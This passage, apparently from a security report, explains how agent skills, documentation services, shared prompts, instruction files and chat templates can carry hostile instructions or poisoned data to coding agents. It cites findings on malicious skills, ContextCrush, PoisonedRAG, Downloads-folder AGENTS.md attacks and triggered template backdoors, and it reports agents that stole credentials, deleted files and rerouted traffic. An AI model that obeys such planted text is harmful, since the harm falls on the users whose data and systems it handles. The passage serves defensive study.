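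The most quoted survey is by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk. They scanned everything in a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Their headline percentages cover 3,984 skills, counted up to 3 February 2026, including some that ClawHub had already removed. The scanner, which combined fixed rules with language-model judges, found at least one critical issue (apparent prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 skills, or 13.4%. The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious, about 1.9% of the total. Eight were still available when the survey was published.

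The 13.4% is the share of skills that set off an alarm, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, since the team had no time to review everything the scanner had flagged. That count also treats copies of one skill under different names as separate skills, and a single publisher had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern. Some of the confirmed cases are ambiguous. The researchers wrote that one skill, which is still available, took "no malicious action per se", although it tried to weaken the agent's safety behaviour. The headline of Snyk's blog post referred to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but 1,467 was the number of skills with any security issue, including ones as minor as careless handling of passwords.

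It is also unclear how much the scanner missed. The researchers report that its critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but those skills came from the ones it had flagged, so a high score was almost guaranteed. *MalSkillBench* later tested a Snyk scanner on a separate collection. Of the skills that scanner flagged, 93.2% were malicious, but it caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills and missed 2,814.

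A second large survey, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour. That is 0.16%, roughly a twelfth of Snyk's confirmed rate. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or about 12%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered three marketplaces and found 82 skills that hid an attack behind a legitimate-looking function. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose over that period from about 600 to more than 3,000.

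| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (security vendor) | 3,984 | Any critical alarm from the scanner | 13.4% |
| Koi (security vendor) | 2,857 | Skills judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (security vendor) | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| ESET, in Palmer (security vendor) | 900,000 | Skills blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
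| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour confirmed | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Hidden attacks only | 0.06% |

The vendors' figures are the four highest, and vendors have a commercial interest in a large number. The gap also arises because studies define "malicious" differently and scanners disagree. Tools for testing a company's own defences look much like attacks, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* puts them in a separate class. *Context Matters* found that marketplaces' own scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When the study took into account the repository around each skill, only 0.52% remained.

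A single campaign can also account for most of the findings in a small marketplace. According to *SkillSieve*, 335 of Koi's 341 findings belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc. Excluding that campaign from both the count and the total lowers Koi's rate from 11.9% to about 0.24%, close to the rates in the larger surveys.

The malicious share also depends on the date of the count. When Koi updated its count on 16 February, it had 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the rate had fallen to about 7.7%. In March, Cisco reported that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, or roughly 20% of the marketplace, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats that figure. Eight hundred skills are 20% of about 4,000, so Cisco probably divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier marketplace size.

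These rates count a skill with no users the same as one with 300,000 installs, so they don't measure a given user's chance of installing something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh as they stood in February. They also counted each skill once, however many versions it had, so their survey cannot show how many clean skills later became harmful through an update. For example, a scan on 5 July would have classed the Paperclip lookalikes as clean.

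## Retrieval services and linked pages as sources of instructions

A user who kept the 5 July copy of a Paperclip lookalike would have kept a harmless skill, because the attacker could change it only through an update. Keeping a fixed copy of the files doesn't help when an agent fetches text from elsewhere while it works, as Heron does every time it looks up a programming question. In November it may read a page that didn't exist in March and that nobody at the firm has read first.

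### How retrieved text reaches the model

A typical retrieval system, as Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has a collection of texts, a retriever that searches them and a language model that reads the results. The retriever converts each text T into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent sends a query Q, four things happen:

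1. The retriever converts Q into an embedding too.
2. It gives each text a similarity score, s(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings and sim measures how close they are.
3. It returns the K texts with the highest scores. K is often five.
4. The program puts these texts into the context window beside the standing instructions and the question, and the model writes its answer.

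The score measures how well a text matches the query and does not depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it. Suppose Heron asks how to issue a refund with the payments library, and the documentation service holds 200,000 passages. The model receives only the five with the highest scores, so it misses the correct passage if that passage ranks sixth.

An agent also writes its own queries, several in a long task, so the operator can't list in advance what it will read. When an outside service runs the search, the operator sees at most the passages it returns.

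### Why a hash is not enough

An operator can reasonably want a plugin to stay the same until the next reviewed release, but a documentation service is meant to change. If the firm had recorded a hash of the payments page in March, November's corrected page would have failed the check, and Heron would have had to stop work or keep using the old function name.

The firm could save the manual for the exact version of the library it uses and hash that copy. This works well for reference material that rarely changes, but not for security advisories or anything else that is useful because it is new.

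The operator therefore has to trust the people who supply text that no one at the firm approves beforehand. Their influence depends on what they control.

| Who has control | What they can change | Which agents are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs a documentation service | Any answer to any query | Every agent that uses the service |
| The author of one document in the service | That document | Agents whose queries bring it into the top results |
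| The owner of a page that a skill links to | The whole page | Every agent that follows the link |

### A linked page that changed after review

In June 2026, AIR reported an experiment in which it wrote a skill for building a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill sent the agent to an outside web address for setup documentation. AIR owned that address, which at first led to Google's real documentation.

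According to The Hacker News, AIR then made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, the bookmarks that many developers treat as recommendations. The submission was accepted after a few days, so the skill appeared under the repository's star count. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page contained instructions for agents to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR. From these messages, AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents that it had reached.

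Every scanner that AIR tried had rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into skills.sh. One of these results is public in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), which records a pass on 2 May. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub had also passed a skill of the same name and described the linked address as the vendor's own domain. The April scan could not have detected what the page would later contain, but it had already misidentified the domain's owner. A reviewer could have caught this error by checking where Google hosts Stitch.

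Like any one-time scan, these scans missed later changes. They also checked only the files in the package, not the linked page. Using more scanners would not have fixed the second problem, though it might help with others. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

AIR's count deserves more caution than its method, because nobody has independently confirmed the count and the company was launching a managed skill marketplace, which it promoted at the end of its write-up. The one outside check on the scale is the skills.sh listing, *brand-landingpage* (2026), which showed about 27,500 installs, so the skill does seem to have spread widely.

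However, installing the skill doesn't mean that an agent followed the new page. If both figures covered the same people, about 95% of installs would have led the agent to run AIR's script. That seems high, because some people install a skill and never use it, and some agents ask before running a download. The two counts may cover different dates, or people may have installed the skill in ways the marketplace didn't count. AIR's method recorded only successes, so it can't show how many agents read the page and refused, or whether local models refused more or less often than hosted ones.

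Other sources support AIR's account of the underlying weakness. The security firm Trail of Bits had got test skills past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that a skill's outside links can change after somebody has vetted it. A firm that wants to use such a skill can save the linked documentation, review it and point the skill to the saved copy.

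### Instructions inside a documentation service

Context7, a service run by Upstash, supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation for software libraries over MCP. A library's owner can attach "Custom Rules", instructions that help an AI assistant use the documentation. These can be useful, for example, when a maintainer wants assistants to avoid a function that the next release will remove.

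Security researchers at Noma Labs found that Context7 passed these rules to agents without filtering them, a flaw they named ContextCrush. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes the researchers' test, in which an assistant asked for a library's documentation and received harmful rules along with it. The assistant then looked for files containing credentials, sent their contents to a repository outside the user's control and deleted local files.

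The documentation tool was read-only. It could look up text but could not open or delete files on the user's computer. The agent did the damage with its other tools, using permissions it already had. A read-only tool does not change files or systems itself, but a model may still do so after reading the tool's output.

The flaw's official severity rating also separates Context7 from the systems connected to it. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives a score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The company VulnCheck supplied the score, and the database's staff had not added their own. VulnCheck recorded no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in Context7 itself, but high losses of all three in the connected systems. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, which is closer to how a user who had lost files would see it.

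Most checks an operator might make on a tool server would have missed this attack. The tool's definition stayed the same, so comparing it with an approved copy would have shown nothing. Pinning the local Context7 package would not have kept the text from changing either, because the service supplied it at each query. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would have fetched the rules without the user's approval. The user would still have had a chance to stop the attack if the host required confirmation before sending data out or deleting files.

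Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleans the rules and adds other safeguards. Public disclosure followed on 5 March, but the database entry appeared only on 18 August. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

Infosecurity Magazine describes the fix as a change to the platform. If so, it probably reached most agents through the same channel that had carried the unfiltered rules, without their operators doing anything. But VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* lists package versions up to 2.1.2 as affected, so operators running those versions should still update.

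Context7 had around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads, so it appears to have been widely used. A single malicious library owner could have reached far fewer developers, because that owner's rules went only to agents that asked about that library. However, Noma Labs warned that people can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores, which could draw more developers to a malicious entry. Anyone who controlled Upstash's servers could have changed the answers about every library.

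### False documents in a large collection

A document can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, if it contains a false claim that the model believes. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early experiment in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose questions and a false answer for each, for example that the chief executive of OpenAI is Tim Cook. Then, in the collection that the model's retriever searched, they planted texts supporting the false answers. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions drawn from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model.

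Five texts in 2.7 million, or about two in a million, are enough because the model receives only the top K results. If K is five and all five planted texts rank highest, the model receives nothing else on the subject. In a collection built from a public wiki, planting a text can be as simple as editing a page. A company's private store is harder to reach, but an insider could plant a text there.

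Zhang and colleagues later tested 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, under common conditions. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions. They attribute the drop from 97% mainly to the change of model, which was necessary because the original was no longer available. When they added more correct texts to the collection, the success rate fell to 11% with a medium number of extra texts and 3% with a large number. The attack that remained most successful on these questions fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

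The original collection usually supplied only one correct text among the top five results, which left most of the places open to planted ones. In the larger collections, correct texts took more of those places. Retrieving more results from the original collection didn't help, because most of the extra ones were irrelevant. A popular library with hundreds of consistent pages is therefore probably harder to misrepresent to a coding agent than an obscure one with a single page.

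Zhang and colleagues found that attacks designed for question answering also worked, with few changes, on the agents they tested, which look up past tasks and their solutions before planning a new one. Other attacks aimed to stop the system from answering, and one simple version succeeded on 85% of the Natural Questions set. Systems that retrieved text only when they needed it were harder to attack, since a planted text has no effect if the system never searches.

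### Results on open-weight models

The most recent of these tests used models that people can run themselves. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several pages. They counted how many responses contained the attacker's chosen answer.

| Model | No planted passages | One per question | Five per question |
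|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, compressed | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 | 80 | 100 |

The larger Llama model did hardly any better than the smaller one. In most successful cases, a single planted passage was enough. All three models date from 2024, so current open-weight models may do better or worse.

These counts overstate how often the models endorsed false claims, because they include answers that mention a claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong therefore had another language model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim. For Llama-3-8B with one planted passage, this lowered the count from 60 to 35, with another nine uncertain. In a check against human reviewers, the judge agreed with them on 64 of its 69 clear verdicts and was uncertain about 26 more answers.

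The choice of measure also changed which defence looked best. Dahal and Xiong adapted TrustRAG, a method that filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts between the remaining ones and the model's existing knowledge. It looked useless when they counted mentions, which stayed at 60, but endorsements fell from 35 to 11. Its effect on accuracy for ordinary questions is unclear, because the judge could not determine whether 147 of 200 HotpotQA answers were correct.

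The researchers also tried a simpler defence, an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but endorsements rose from 35 to 61, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Different wording might work better, but an operator should not assume that a warning in the standing instructions helps.

Detectors that look for odd patterns in the similarity scores did well against one planted passage but failed against five. Two of them caught 59 of the 60 successful one-passage attacks on HotpotQA, but none of the 96 successful five-passage attacks. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out among genuine ones, whereas five planted passages mostly resemble each other.

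In all these experiments the attacker controlled only a few documents, which had to compete with genuine ones for a place in the results. The company that runs Heron's documentation service, however, can choose all five passages, so adding correct pages to the collection would not protect the firm against that company or an intruder on its servers. The firm would need to compare the answers with a source the company doesn't control, such as the manual that came with the library.

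False documentation and ContextCrush also need different defences. Designs that separate data from instructions could stop an agent from following a command hidden in a manual, but they would not stop Heron from relying on a manual that names the wrong function for checking a payment. Heron would be working as intended when it put that mistake into the firm's code.

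## Settings, instruction files and chat templates

Heron looks up documentation during a task, but other files take effect before the task begins. When someone at the firm starts Heron, the program downloads its settings, looks for instruction files in the current folder and loads the chat template. Some of these files add text to the model's input, while others control what the program may do without asking or which server it connects to.

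An agent's program usually reaches its model through a server address, even when both are on the same machine. Anyone who can change that address can redirect the agent to a different model. The firm's weights file would still be on the disk, unused but unchanged, so a hash check would not detect the switch.

### Settings that the maker manages

Makers of agents can manage settings on their customers' machines much as makers of browsers and phone apps do. The process usually goes like this:

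1. The program asks the maker's server for the current settings and identifies its version and often the customer's account.
2. The server returns a settings file, or replies that nothing has changed.
3. The program combines the new values with the user's own settings. If two values conflict, a fixed order of precedence decides which one applies.
4. The program applies the result and may keep a copy in case it can't reach the server next time.

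Heron does this only when it starts. Other programs also poll, meaning they check again at regular intervals while running. If a program polls once an hour, a new setting, whether a security fix or a mistake, reaches a running copy after 30 minutes on average and every connected copy within the hour.

For an operator, the order of precedence in the third step matters most. The firm can require confirmation before Heron deletes a file, but the maker can switch that requirement off remotely unless the firm's own values come first. In larger companies, the operator's IT department may choose the settings through a website that the maker runs. The department then approves ordinary changes, but the maker's server still delivers them, so an intruder on that server could send settings the department hasn't approved.

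The server can also send different settings to different customers. For example, a maker might try a new confirmation rule on 5% of accounts, so two identical installations would behave differently. An operator who blocks the settings server avoids these changes but misses urgent fixes. Before blocking it, the operator should check what the program does without the server, because the built-in defaults may be less strict than the settings it has been receiving.

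### Shared prompts that choose a server

Developers also share prompts and complete agents through public hubs. One hub belongs to LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the firm Noma Security had found a serious flaw there and named it AgentSmith. A shared agent could include a setting that sent all of a user's traffic through a server chosen by the agent's author.

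People who tried such an agent would have exposed their prompts, uploaded files and possibly the access keys they used to pay for a model. Copying the agent into a company's own workspace also copied the setting, so the leak would have continued. Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024. LangChain fixed it on 6 November and now warns users before they copy an agent with a custom server setting. According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, neither company found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

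Most of the concern was about stolen data, but Hackread also notes that the server in the middle could have altered the model's replies. Pinning the copied agent would not have prevented this, because a pinned copy keeps the same server address and the server's owner can still change its behavior.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), an advisory from May 2026, covers a related problem in LangSmith's developer toolkit, which applications can use to fetch a prompt from the hub by name. Besides the prompt's text, the download can set the model, the server address and the headers sent with each request. These are supported features, and the advisory recommends treating a prompt as "executable configuration rather than plain text". Before version 0.6.0, the toolkit treated a stranger's public prompt like one from the user's own organisation. Private prompts also carry some risk, because anyone with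 a leaked access key could replace them.

If an application fetches a public prompt by name every time it starts, the prompt's author can change the application's instructions remotely. Storing a reviewed version of the prompt prevents this, but the responses from any outside server that the prompt names can still change.

Miggo Security found another LangSmith flaw, which involved the address the platform sent requests to. LangChain fixed it by accepting only addresses that the user had already approved in the account's settings. Customers of the hosted service received the fix automatically in December 2025, while those who ran their own copy had to upgrade. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited this flaw either.

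A list of approved addresses would also suit an agent with a local model. If the firm's firewall blocked Heron from contacting outside model servers, changing its model address to an outside server would make Heron fail noticeably rather than quietly send the firm's code there.

### An approved configuration that could change

Outsiders can sometimes change files on the operator's own disk too. Many software projects keep the agent's configuration in the same repository as the code, so that everyone on the team gets the same tools. Anyone who can edit the repository can also edit the configuration.

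Cursor reads a project file that lists MCP servers. Each entry gives a server's name and the command that starts it on the user's computer. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, showed that Cursor tied this approval only to the server's name. If somebody later replaced the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the user opened the project.

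Many people could have made such a change. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136* explains that an attacker needed either permission to edit the shared repository or a way to alter files on the user's machine. A colleague's stolen password would have been enough. Tenable lists the severity as 7.2 out of 10 and reports no exploitation before the disclosure.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

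This prevents unapproved changes to the configuration entry and works much like comparing hashes. But a team that edits its configuration every week will see many approval requests, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them. The approval also covers only the command, so a package that the command fetches without naming a version can still change.

### Instruction files in the working folder

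Coding agents also look for an instruction file in the folder where they start. A project's developers use it to explain, for example, how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. The most common format is AGENTS.md. Codex, Cursor and other agents read it, and Claude Code has done so since September 2026 if it finds no file in its own format, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

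An agent treats the instructions in a project's instruction file as coming from the people it works for, but in a shared project they come from whoever last edited the file. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two harmless examples. The maintainers of NetworkManager and systemd, two widely used pieces of Linux software, were receiving computer-written contributions that no person had read. Both projects added instructions that make visiting agents mark their work so that maintainers can recognise it. Their reasons are good, but the instructions make other people's agents do something their operators never asked for.

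*Markdown Is the New Executable*, an October 2026 report by the security company Forever Security, describes a coding agent on a customer's computer that tried to install a known malicious package. The agent was following a hostile instruction file in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the agent. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

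The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or a request for permission. Operating systems ask the user before running a downloaded program, but they give no such warning for a text file. The researchers showed that a web page could deliver an instruction file this way, which is a plausible explanation for the customer's file, though there may be others.

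*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions in the attacker's file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package, and the researchers ran the real one once on an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would have run in later sessions on other projects, even if the planted file had been deleted.

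Claude Code was harder to mislead. The researchers had to write a different file, which Claude Code followed about half the time. When it did, it changed the address of its model server, so its requests, including the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. The two percentages come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other. They also don't show how an agent running on local weights would react.

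Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. A company with a thousand employees may count as one of these customers even if only one employee has ever done this. Forever also warns that every user of a coding agent who has a web browser is exposed, but by its own account, the agent must be running in the folder where the file lands.

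Forever Security seems too pessimistic in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. According to Markovic, Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Codex therefore ties trust to a folder whose contents can change, much as Cursor tied approval to a name. A maker could have its agent ask the user again whenever an instruction file appears or changes, as Cursor now does for tool servers, or never trust the Downloads folder. People who work in busy shared projects might find the extra questions annoying.

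*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) recommends that users never start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and that they treat instruction files like code they are about to run. Treating the files this way also helps when the change comes from inside a project. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a compromised software package could alter the instruction file that Codex reads. An attacker who can do this can already run code on the machine, but changing the file also lets them influence the agent's later work. NVIDIA's suggested fixes include pinning exact package versions and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes.

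### What a chat template does on every call

The chat template comes with the model and converts the stored list of messages into the text the model reads. For a short exchange, that text might contain a marker for the standing instructions, the instructions, a marker for the user's turn, the question, and a marker after which the model begins its answer. Templates can also contain conditions and loops, for example to include tool definitions only when the agent has tools.

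*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat template as a function. If m is the list of messages and T is the template, the model's input is T(m), and a model with weights θ produces output y with probability p_θ(y | T(m)). Replacing T can change the output even if the messages stay the same. The template runs on every call to the model, so it runs at each step of an agent's task. It also runs after the program has checked the user's message or a retrieved page for hostile text, so those checks don't cover what the template adds.

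Many people who run models locally download them in a format called GGUF, which combines the weights, the chat template and other information in one file. Developers usually publish the full-size weights, and volunteers produce compressed GGUF versions that fit on ordinary computers. A user who trusts a well-known developer may therefore get the template from a volunteer. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, with 3,130 distinct templates.

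A hash of a GGUF file covers the template as well as the weights. But if the operator records the hash after downloading a volunteer's version, they can use it only to check that the file hasn't changed since then, not that the template matches the developer's.

### Experiments with altered templates

Fogel and colleagues tested what a dishonest distributor could do by changing only the template. Their altered templates took effect only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. They tested 18 open-weight models from seven families on factual questions, using 500 questions for each of the four combinations of template (original or altered) and phrase (present or absent).

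With the altered template and the phrase together, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of normal on average, which the researchers regard as no measurable loss. The largest difference was 6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B.

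Larger models were generally more affected than smaller ones from the same family:

| Family | Accuracy of a small model on triggered questions | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 19.2% (1 billion weights) | 7.2% (8 billion) | 0.2% (70 billion) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.2% (3 billion) | 9.8% (7 billion) | 2.0% (72 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 11.0% (2 billion) | 5.2% (9 billion) | 4.6% (27 billion) |

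The researchers think this is because better models follow instructions more faithfully, including those in a template, but they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Qwen3-4B was the most resistant of the 18 models and answered 68% of triggered questions correctly, while the larger Qwen3-8B answered 30% correctly.

The inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model, made little difference to the attack's success rate. When the researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, the rate varied by less than 5% on average. All four engines run the template that comes with the file.

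They then tested agents using three models in 3,868 episodes across two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking and travel booking, the altered template made the agent carry out the attacker's task in 69% of triggered episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. In most cases where the attack failed with Qwen3-8B, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning, so its low rate doesn't seem to reflect caution.

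On the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B chose the attacker's tool in 83% of triggered episodes and GPT-OSS-20B in 34%. But GPT-OSS-20B also chose that tool in 17% of episodes with the original template, so the altered template accounts for only about half of its 34%.

The researchers tried four defences on these benchmarks, and none was useful in practice. Three had little or no effect. The fourth, an added instruction to ignore suspicious commands, reduced the rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. All four are designed to protect the model from hostile text in tools and documents, whereas the template's text appears in the same position as the operator's standing instructions.

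An operator who tests a model on ordinary questions before installing it would probably not notice such a template. Reading the template is a much better check because, unlike billions of weights, it is plain text that a person can inspect before loading the model.

### Templates in the wild, and who checks them

Nobody appears to have found a malicious template in real use. In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk describes looking for one in January 2026, when Hugging Face listed about 156,000 GGUF models. He used a program to extract the templates, then removed duplicates and irrelevant differences, which left roughly 50 worth inspecting. Some differed from the template shown on the model's web page, but for ordinary reasons, such as support for another program. Hodgkinson called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

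Hodgkinson's survey is fairly good evidence that malicious templates were not common in early 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none. The survey counted about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model, whereas Fogel and colleagues' figures from three months later come to about ten files per repository. Hodgkinson may have read only some of the files in each repository. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) still described the number of tampered templates in circulation as an open question. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells a product that detects such templates.

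Hugging Face scans uploaded files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, which they later removed, and the scans raised no warning. They explain that each scanner works as intended, but that the scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats. None of them checks what a template instructs a model to do.

The researchers contacted Hugging Face about the behaviour on 6 June 2025. A week later, the company decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system, but said it would consider the matter in future versions. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied on the day it was contacted that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

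The platforms' position has some merit. People change templates for many legitimate reasons, such as adding a company's standing instructions, and a platform can't easily tell which changes a given user wants. Comparing every template with the developer's original would produce many false alarms. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for suspicious combinations of features instead, but they concede that a careful attacker could avoid detection.

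The comparison is much easier for an operator with one or two models. The firm that runs Heron could extract the template from its file, compare it with the one in the developer's own repository and read any lines that differ. Ruling out a false alarm would take a few minutes. The researchers have released a tool that does this, but users have to know that the template exists and is worth checking, and LM Studio's answer leaves that to them.

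Sandboxing restricts what a chat template can do on the computer. In 2024 a researcher found that a template could run arbitrary code through llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, and the maintainers fixed the flaw by sandboxing templates. An up-to-date version therefore protects the computer, but a template can still change the model's input, because templates are meant to write that input.

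That position also makes templates useful for defence. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's text as untrusted and remove anything in it that imitates the markers between messages. Together with cautious standing instructions, these raised the rate at which models refused malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and the models refused none of the harmless questions. The test used only one model from each family and 100 malicious requests per model. It also covered only attacks by users, so it doesn't suggest that a good template can protect against a bad one. The researchers recommend controlling who writes templates and where they come from, for example through signatures, instead of restricting what templates can do.

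### When files packaged with a model stay open to change

A harmful template already in a file when the operator downloads it is a serious problem, but it isn't a remote control channel, because nobody can change it later from outside. A packaged file can become such a channel, depending on how the software loads it.

| What the software loads | Can an outsider change it after the operator's check? |
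|---|---|
| A saved copy on the operator's disk | No |
| One exact commit from the model's repository | No |
| The latest version in the repository, at every start | Yes, including the template |
| The latest version, with program code from the repository | Yes, and the new code can act without going through the model |

Program code can have the widest effects. Some models have an unusual design that standard loading software doesn't support, so their developers put the missing code in the repository. The loader can download this code and run it with the user's permissions. In Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, the user has to allow this explicitly. Unless the user also specifies a commit, that approval covers whatever code the repository contains the next time the software fetches it. Settings that block such code can also fail. *Trust Disabled, Code Executed*,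 a report Fogel published in October 2026, describes arbitrary code execution in the model loader of Unsloth, a toolkit for adapting models.

Saving or pinning the repository's files protects the agent only from later changes to those files. If their code downloads something else when it runs, the operator has to save and check that as well.

If the firm stops Heron from downloading the latest template, the firm will miss later corrections, and a faulty template can make a model's answers worse. When the developer publishes a new version, someone at the firm can read the changed lines and decide whether to install it.

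## How far local models obey fetched text, and designs that limit the effect

The firm that runs Heron can save a reviewed copy of its chat template, but the agent will still read documentation that nobody at the firm has approved. Such text does harm only if the model acts on it and the program carries out the action. How often models act on it varies widely across models and tests. The operator mostly decides which actions the program allows.

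### Hostile tool definitions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models react to hostile instructions in a tool's description. Its 1,348 test cases used 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools. In each case, the model was given the server's genuine tools and one extra tool with a hostile description, followed by an ordinary user request. The extra tool never ran; the attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the hostile instructions.

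The researchers used 20 model settings, testing some models both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for the open-weight Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Simple averages of the results for open-weight models and for hosted ones, whose developers keep the weights on their own servers, look like this:

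| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 53% (6 settings) | 20% (9 settings) |
| Hosted models | 56% (3 settings) | 38% (2 settings) |

The open-weight models in this test were no easier to mislead than the hosted ones. Turning on reasoning made a much bigger difference, raising the attacks' success rate against each of the four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 percentage points. Wang and colleagues think that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including hostile ones.

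A model can have a low attack success rate in this test without recognising the attack. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile description, but in 18.9% of failures it tried to call the hostile tool itself. The benchmark counts these attempts as failed attacks, but they would still concern an operator.

The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, changed a single value in a call that the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. A confirmation dialog that showed only the tool's name would not reveal the change. The test had no confirmation step and recorded only the calls that models proposed, so it measured whether they obeyed the fetched text, not whether damage followed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

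### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The attackers controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email, a web page or a file in a code repository. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

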